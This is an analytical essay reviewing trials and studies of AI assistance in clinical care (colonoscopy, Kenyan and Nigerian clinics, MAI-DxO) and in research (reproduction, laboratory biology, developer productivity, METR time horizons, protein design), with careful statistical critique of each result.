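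The decline could also have occurred because the later patients had fewer adenomas. That would fit the detection rate with the AI on, which was also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly. Randomised trials of such software have found an average gain of eight points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, which could mean that its first figure was high by chance.

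Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was no real improvement on the first period.

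The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of attention might be real but temporary. The Norwegian study also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, and some of its inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last period. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials designed to settle the question.

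In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not harmful in itself for doctors to do less of a task the software handles well, because they can focus elsewhere, but that it becomes dangerous if nobody can take over when the software fails or misleads. They recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and track doctors' performance with and without it separately.

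## Language models in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

A language model can comment on almost any patient, unlike breast-screening software, which looks for one disease in one kind of image. That breadth makes language models attractive where one clinician has to treat every kind of complaint with no specialist nearby. In Kenya that clinician is often a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda Health employs more than 100 of them. Researchers have done two large studies of AI Consult there. They mainly rated the officers' notes in the first and followed what happened to patients in the second.

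AI Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the notes as the officer writes them and responds with green, yellow or red, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems for each colour. If the officer changes the plan after a red warning, the model checks it again. Early versions gave red warnings for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda loosened the rule, but missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still trigger a red warning.

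### Fewer errors in the records

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of the researchers. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are approximate, calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

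| Errors in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians often disagreed about what was an error. Where two of them rated the same record, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of 0.22. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

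kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The Penda raters' kappa of 0.22 means that two physicians agreed about 61% of the time, given that about half of the treatments were rated as errors and chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions agreed 59% of the time. Because the Penda raters did not know who had the tool, their disagreement would tend to make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one.

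A bigger worry is that the raters saw only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with it and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer can look careless to a rater. More complete notes probably explain some of the improvement in histories. They are a weaker explanation for the treatment results, because the raters also found fewer wrong drugs.

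When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the records, its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. The researchers suggest the clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. If so, developers who use one model to grade work done with another's help could overestimate the benefit.

Penda also coached the clinicians who had the tool. At first they left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the comparison group, whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. Managers then told each clinician how often they did this and how they ranked among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool, a difference that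 chance could explain. The 13% reduction is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Feedback had also improved doctors' diagnoses in the English study of abdominal pain.

Patients' reports could not show whether the better notes meant better care. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. A trial needed a better measure of whether treatment had worked.

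### The trial of treatment failure

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a cluster-randomised trial that ran at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

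Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, then decided whether each reported event was a failure.

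| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failures were rare enough that this is close to a ratio of risks, so the result is compatible with anything from 45% fewer failures to 8% more.

The panel also reviewed 2,000 records and again preferred those written with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the team found little change in the particular actions it counted. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% without it, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5%. Neither difference was significant. Spending on antibiotics was about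 $0.15 lower per patient, more than the model's cost of $0.04 per patient, though the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

Fourteen days is too short to reveal some benefits. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (NPR story, Michigan Public, 2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow message prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that a specialist traced to a heart defect. Without the message, she would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. If the cold had then cleared up, the visit would probably have counted as a success under the trial's measure.

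### How the adjusted result can favour the tool

Patients with AI Consult had slightly more treatment failures, but the adjusted odds ratio suggests fewer, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The analysis included 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it at the Zimmerman clinic, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients had the tool, the raw totals would make it look worse than it was. The totals in the SCREEN sepsis trial may have similarly hidden a benefit, because patients with visible alerts tended to arrive later, when more patients had COVID-19.

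The trial's statistical model estimated the tool's effect while allowing baseline risk to differ between clinics and between officers. Allowing for officers also matters because a few officers with many failures could distort the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates by clinic, so readers can't check how much of the shift came from clinics and how much from officers.

The adjustment was part of the main analysis, and a comparison that ignored the clinics would have been misleading. Still, the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the tool's apparent benefit could be due to chance. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted fall in the odds. It said the decrease was not statistically significant, but did not mention that there were eight more failures with the tool than without it. Agweyu and colleagues report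 that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because their model pulled the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average.

### Rare failures need large trials

The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The number of patients needed in each group to detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is approximately

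*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (its statistical power). For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than an unrelated one would. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this. Doing the same here would raise the figure to 16,200 per group. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients, as they did, would raise it to 18,000 per group, or 36,000 in total. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would have taken more than ten months.

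The team had planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a smaller fall takes far more patients, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. With the 9,347 patients it analysed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. Halving the failure rate was a lot to expect of a tool that comments on notes, especially at clinics that already audited their clinicians and gave them feedback.

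Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. He may have meant a difference in rarer events. Only 31 patients in the two groups died or went to hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. By contrast, the formula gives about 600 records per group, before allowing for clustering, to detect the 2025 study's fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%. Investigators can therefore detect a change in clinical notes much sooner than a change in patients' health.

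The trial is also too small to rule out rare harm. The panel attributed none of the deaths or hospital stays to the tool, but by the rule of three, zero cases in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.064%, or about 260 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This limit assumes that the panel would have recognised harm caused by the tool.

### A thousand red warnings

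The same panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At the end of the 2025 study, 35% of visits drew an initial red warning. If that rate still held and every clinician had the tool, 1,000 visits a day would produce at least 350 warnings, and officers would have to recognise about 15 with unsafe or inappropriate advice while acting on the rest.

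Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They took the advice much more seriously than the New York clinicians took drug alerts. But the panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about the advice unjustified.

Officers rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so 71.6% is not the rate at which they rejected good advice. In at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions, they had followed the advice at least in part. Few of these decisions can be cases of automation bias, since the panel rated only 42 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The panel's main complaint was probably that officers had followed good advice incompletely, for example by changing a drug but not ordering the recommended test.

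The panel may have been too harsh, because it judged from records, which may not show an officer's good reasons. The patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. The model's ratings also sometimes failed to account for reasons that were in the record. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red ratings for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

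Reviewing red warnings can't show what the tool missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last treatment check was red, and in 34% of visits where it was green. Some of those errors are debatable, since the physicians often disagreed. Even so, an officer who treats green as proof that the plan is sound will often be wrong.

### Reviewers who had examined the patient

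Researchers can get round the limits of written records by having a second clinician examine the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers with three years' training saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, so the model's advice did not affect anyone's care.

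The physician later rated both of the worker's plans without being told which was which. Until late February, a software error always listed the worker's initial plan first, so the ratings come only from patients seen after that. Three academic physicians also reviewed the written plans of 59 patients. These patients were chosen because the treating physician had seen serious potential harm in the initial plan or a large change between the two plans. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

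| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before the advice | Change after the advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 points (−4 to +2) |
| Treating physicians, 59 selected patients | 93% | −3.6 points (−13 to +6) |
| Academic physicians, same 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 points (−24 to −7) |

The academics saw a clear improvement, but the treating physicians saw little or none. They did find slightly fewer cases of missing drugs (down 2.5 points from 38%) and missing care instructions, but also more useless tests. The workers themselves thought the model had helped them give better care to 95% of patients. They reported an error in its advice for only 0.5%, though reporting one meant writing an explanation.

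The evidence that the two sets of reviewers disagreed is weaker than it looks. Their estimates for the 59 patients that both rated differ by about 12 points, but if the estimates were independent, a gap of that size could just about be due to chance. The result for all 450 patients is firmer, because it rules out an improvement of more than about four points as judged by the treating physicians.

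Only long-term follow-up could show whether the academics or the treating physicians were right. Abaluck and colleagues think that much of the gap between the two groups' assessments came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the model had prompted workers to address. The academics had more training and may have given proper weight to the risk of a later stroke. The treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs, or thought that blood pressure was not the problem that had brought them in. The study also had no group of workers who revised their plans without advice, so some of the improvement the academics saw could have come from workers taking a second look at the case.

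Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After receiving the model's advice, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model's advice was to confirm malaria before treating it, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

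Workers also added 27 tests for anaemia, and only one was positive. Since 11% of the patients screened had anaemia, testing 27 at random would find about three cases on average. The shortfall could be chance, since random testing would find one case or none about one time in five, but there was no sign that the model picked the right patients to test. The share of patients who got the wrong treatment for the three conditions hardly changed.

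### Whether people can pick out the good advice

Developers often argue that an AI adviser's mistakes matter less because a trained person decides what to accept. Abaluck and colleagues tested this argument in the Nigerian study. They used a later model, GPT-5, to classify each suggested change by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the treating physician's and whether the worker made it.

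| Effect of the suggestion | Suggested per 100 patients | Followed per 100 patients | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 198 | 74 | 37% |
| Further from it | 132 | 44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 45 | 9 | 19% |
| All | 376 | 127 | 34% |

Workers followed about a third of the suggestions and barely distinguished helpful ones from harmful ones. Of the changes they made, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% if they had chosen at random.

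By this measure, the workers would have done better with less caution. For every 100 patients, they made 30 more changes in the right direction than in the wrong one (74 − 44). Accepting every suggestion would have raised that difference to 66 (198 − 132), and accepting only the right ones would have raised it to 198. For laboratory tests, however, they would have done better to ignore every suggestion, because more than half led away from the physician's plan. These calculations treat every change as equally important and the physician's plan as correct. The plan was sometimes wrong, and the physicians missed about as many cases of anaemia as the workers did.

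One explanation is that the model had poor information. It read only the worker's notes, which would omit a swollen ankle if the worker didn't notice it. To test this explanation, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's account of the patient's symptoms and examination, together with the worker's plan. The model's advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

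The workers had much less training than the physicians, and they knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. An experienced doctor might filter advice better. But a company that relies on users to catch errors should measure whether they can. A company testing a research assistant could mix suggestions that specialists have already judged good or bad, then compare how often scientists accept each kind.

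### Much higher scores on simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the simulation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal also supplied the cases for INTERNIST-1. The doctor or AI system being tested starts without the full case and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only on request.

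EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These results are impressive, and the test is harder than one that gives the software a tidy summary, as MYCIN received. But the physicians were generalists, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. The simulation also supplies whatever the system requests from a complete file, whereas a clinician in Kano has to get the history from a sick person and notice what is wrong. Because MAI-DxO worked alone, its score doesn't show how much a clinician would improve by using it.

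Penda used GPT-4o in both studies, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. According to IT之家, MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its progress came from better underlying models. The Kenyan result is therefore not a good estimate of what a current model could do. A stronger model would probably give unsafe advice less often and miss fewer of the errors that GPT-4o marked green.

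But it would not remove every obstacle that the African studies found. Officers followed most of GPT-4o's red warnings only in part, even though the panel approved of more than nine in ten of them. Treatment failures would still be rare, so showing a modest benefit would require tens of thousands of patients. A model that asks questions, as MAI-DxO does, might obtain some of the information missing from the notes, but it would take more of the clinician's time.

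Few researchers are running the trials that could answer these questions. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) counts 84 randomised trials among studies published since 2023, or 0.7% of the total. The number of studies per quarter grew 45-fold over that time, but the share with a randomised or other prospective design has not risen since mid-2025.

Microsoft plans a prospective study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its conclusions with those of physicians who assess the same patients independently, much as in Kano. The study should show whether the system can take a history from a real person, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

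## Controlled tests of AI assistants in research

There have been far fewer randomised trials of AI assistants for researchers than of those for doctors. The main trials covered social science, biology and software, and all used models from 2025 or earlier. Most of the newer evidence lacks a comparison group working without AI, so the best-designed studies tested the oldest models.

### Reproducing social-science papers

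In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce papers from leading social-science journals by rerunning the analysis on the original data and checking whether they got the published numbers. They also looked for coding errors and proposed robustness checks, extra analyses that show whether a result depends on one choice of method. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as a helper, and in the rest ChatGPT took the lead with minimal human oversight.

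The reproduction rate was 94% for teams without AI, 91% for teams assisted by ChatGPT and 37% for teams led by ChatGPT. The AI-led teams also found fewer errors of every kind, proposed weaker checks and took longer. The assisted teams did about as well as teams without AI on most measures, but found significantly fewer major coding errors. Automation bias or time lost to writing prompts could explain this difference. However, it was one significant difference among several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

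The trial had little chance of showing that ChatGPT helps people reproduce results. Teams without it succeeded 94% of the time, so ChatGPT could have raised the success rate by six percentage points at most. If the three groups were equal in size, with about 34 teams each, the gap between 94% and 91% is a difference of one team.

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that even a 37% success rate could be useful where nobody has the time or money to check papers. A success would be informative, because ChatGPT is unlikely to arrive at the published numbers by accident, but a journal editor would learn very little from a failure. Out of 100 papers like those in the trial, AI-led teams would fail to reproduce 63, while people working without AI would fail on about six. At least 57 of the 63 failures, or 90%, would therefore be the fault of the AI-led team rather than the paper.

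The 37% figure is almost certainly out of date. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound on what AI can do, and agents now write and run code for hours without help. The result on major errors may be out of date too, but better models won't necessarily improve it, because people may check less carefully when an assistant is nearly always right.

### Benchmark scores and practical laboratory work

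By mid-2025, language models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether those scores carried over to practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. The team gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without language models. Scientists who did not know the participants' groups judged the results.

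Four people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that many experts had expected a larger benefit. But so few people finished that the result is compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as people without AI. Detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would take about 320 people per group, by the formula used above for the Kenyan trial.

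Results on individual steps were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are sequential and a few capable people who get far will raise the rate for every step they complete. An analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The models probably gave a modest benefit, much smaller than their benchmark scores suggested.

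One reason for the gap is that a benchmark question already contains the facts needed to answer it. In the laboratory, participants had to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand. Hong and colleagues found from the chat transcripts that participants often struggled to get accurate answers for their particular task. The health workers in Kano had a similar problem because the model could only respond to what they had noticed and written down.

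Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, all much less capable than those of late 2026. The participants were also novices, whereas most AI research assistants are meant for trained scientists. Experts need less help with the basics but are better at spotting bad answers, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they would gain.

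### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested experienced users between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers from large open-source software projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers could not distort the comparison.

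The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. In a later update, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. One possible reason is that supervising an AI takes less effort than writing code, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

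Companies that sell research assistants often rely on this kind of estimate. For example, Stephen Francis reported doing some genetic analyses with Anthropic's Claude Science in about a tenth of the usual time. The developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they thought (119 / 80). If Francis was wrong by the same factor, his analyses still took only about 15% of the usual time. A reported saving of 20% is much less reliable, because an error of that size can turn it into a loss.

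### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial.

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

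Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, though chance could explain either result. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit, because developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

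Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 32 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Using METR's published data, TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of which tasks AI will help with, even if they are bad at judging how much.

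These difficulties are a strong reason to run a controlled trial before an assistant goes into general use. Once people depend on the assistant, those who benefit most from it will be the hardest to recruit for a comparison group.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI best. The pilot measures how much a newer model improves on an older one, but not how much either improves on working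 without AI.

The 19% slowdown is therefore too old to quote as a current result. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than its early-2025 estimates had indicated, and both models in the pilot are newer than anything the original developers used. The finding that people misjudge their own speed may well still hold, since it depends on the users as much as on the software.

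### Task lengths on benchmarks and at work

METR also measures what models can do alone, mainly by their time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

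The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the measure to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's estimates of human time were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

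An extra hour of time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the method fits a curve linking each model's chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

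Whether these horizons apply to real work matters more to anyone choosing an assistant. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of them. This implies a horizon of roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure, though the comparison is only approximate because the two figures come from different models. Staff probably delegate tasks that they think an agent can do, which would make the agents look better than they are on research tasks in general. But some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would have the opposite effect.

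Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a much larger gap. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds that forecasts based on METR's data imply 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work, which would be about 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. METR measured 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and a model's horizon at 80% is always shorter, so some of the gap comes from the forecast rather than METR's measurements. Even so, a laboratory that wants an agent to succeed 80% of the time should expect to give it tasks much shorter than the headline figure.

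### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Some of the strongest recent claims about AI in research concern AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment that METR carried out at Anthropic. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

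METR had access that few outsiders get, but other outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment compares two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed to any difference it found.

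Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate is based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate. Lines of code are a process measure, and an AI can easily write more of them than a task needs.

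### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It claimed to have followed about a thousand scientists at a large, unnamed company as they began using an AI tool to design materials. The scientists supposedly discovered 44% more materials with the tool. The paper seemed to provide the missing evidence, a large study of professional scientists doing their normal work.

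The paper spread quickly. Futurism lists *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* among the outlets that covered it. The MIT economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, championed it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* collection includes a March 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress.

The news digest *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs* reports that a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned parts of the paper in January 2025. Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in February. On 16 May the university published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), stating that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and contacted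 the journal considering it. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion.

MIT did not publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy, so the public record doesn't show exactly what was wrong with the data. The paper provides no reliable information about whether AI helps materials scientists, so the 44% figure should carry no weight. Discrediting that figure isn't evidence that AI fails to help them.

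Journalists and economists began citing the paper before it had passed peer review, and readers had no way to check its data. The person who raised concerns knew the field the paper studied, while most of its early admirers knew economics. A laboratory that wants to rely on a study of an assistant should ask who besides the author has seen the data, and whether a specialist in the work finds the results believable.

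### Proteins that OpenAI's models designed

A laboratory experiment can settle some questions without relying on the author's or the user's judgement. In November 2026 OpenAI published one such test, in which GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets.

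This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but GPT-6.2 designed only the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of the whole process, after those models had removed the designs that looked worst. To measure GPT-6.2's contribution, researchers would need to put shapes from another source through the same steps and test them against the same targets.

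RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. Success rates depend heavily on the target, so the comparison doesn't show that RFdiffusion is twice as good. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, about 64, the success rates ranged from 28% to under 2%. A different set of five targets could easily have doubled or halved the overall rate.

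OpenAI also had its models rewrite parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound the target. Of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) could still bind. These rates are much higher partly because the models started from molecules that already worked.

Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug. A protein that binds its target may also bind other things, fall apart or have no useful effect in the body, and the tests did not check for these problems. But the result doesn't depend on whether an expert finds the design plausible, and a laboratory can repeat the test each time the model changes.

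### A finding that rested on few samples

Design tools may be easier to test than tools that propose new ideas. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) use an economic model to argue that the benefits of AI differ between fields and between stages of research. They contrast strong design aids with subtler tools for generating questions. A pilot at the University of Melbourne shows how hard it can be to judge the output of the second kind of tool.

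Three teams gave public datasets to an AI "co-scientist", which can work alone for up to twelve hours and then write a report. In *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science*, Keenan describes how Lisa Hui's team asked it to reanalyse their published data on proteins in amniotic fluid. The AI's main finding was a mechanism by which cells appeared to sort proteins differently as pregnancy advanced. The team found that this rested on a small number of samples with weak statistical support. They also had a simpler explanation, that different tissues release proteins into the fluid as the fetus grows.

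Software that searches a large dataset will often find false trends like this one. If it checks 1,000 proteins for a trend and none of them has one, about 50 will still pass the usual 5% significance test. The software can then write a convincing explanation for any of the 50. Hui's team caught the problem because they knew the data and the biology well, but a new student might have missed it.

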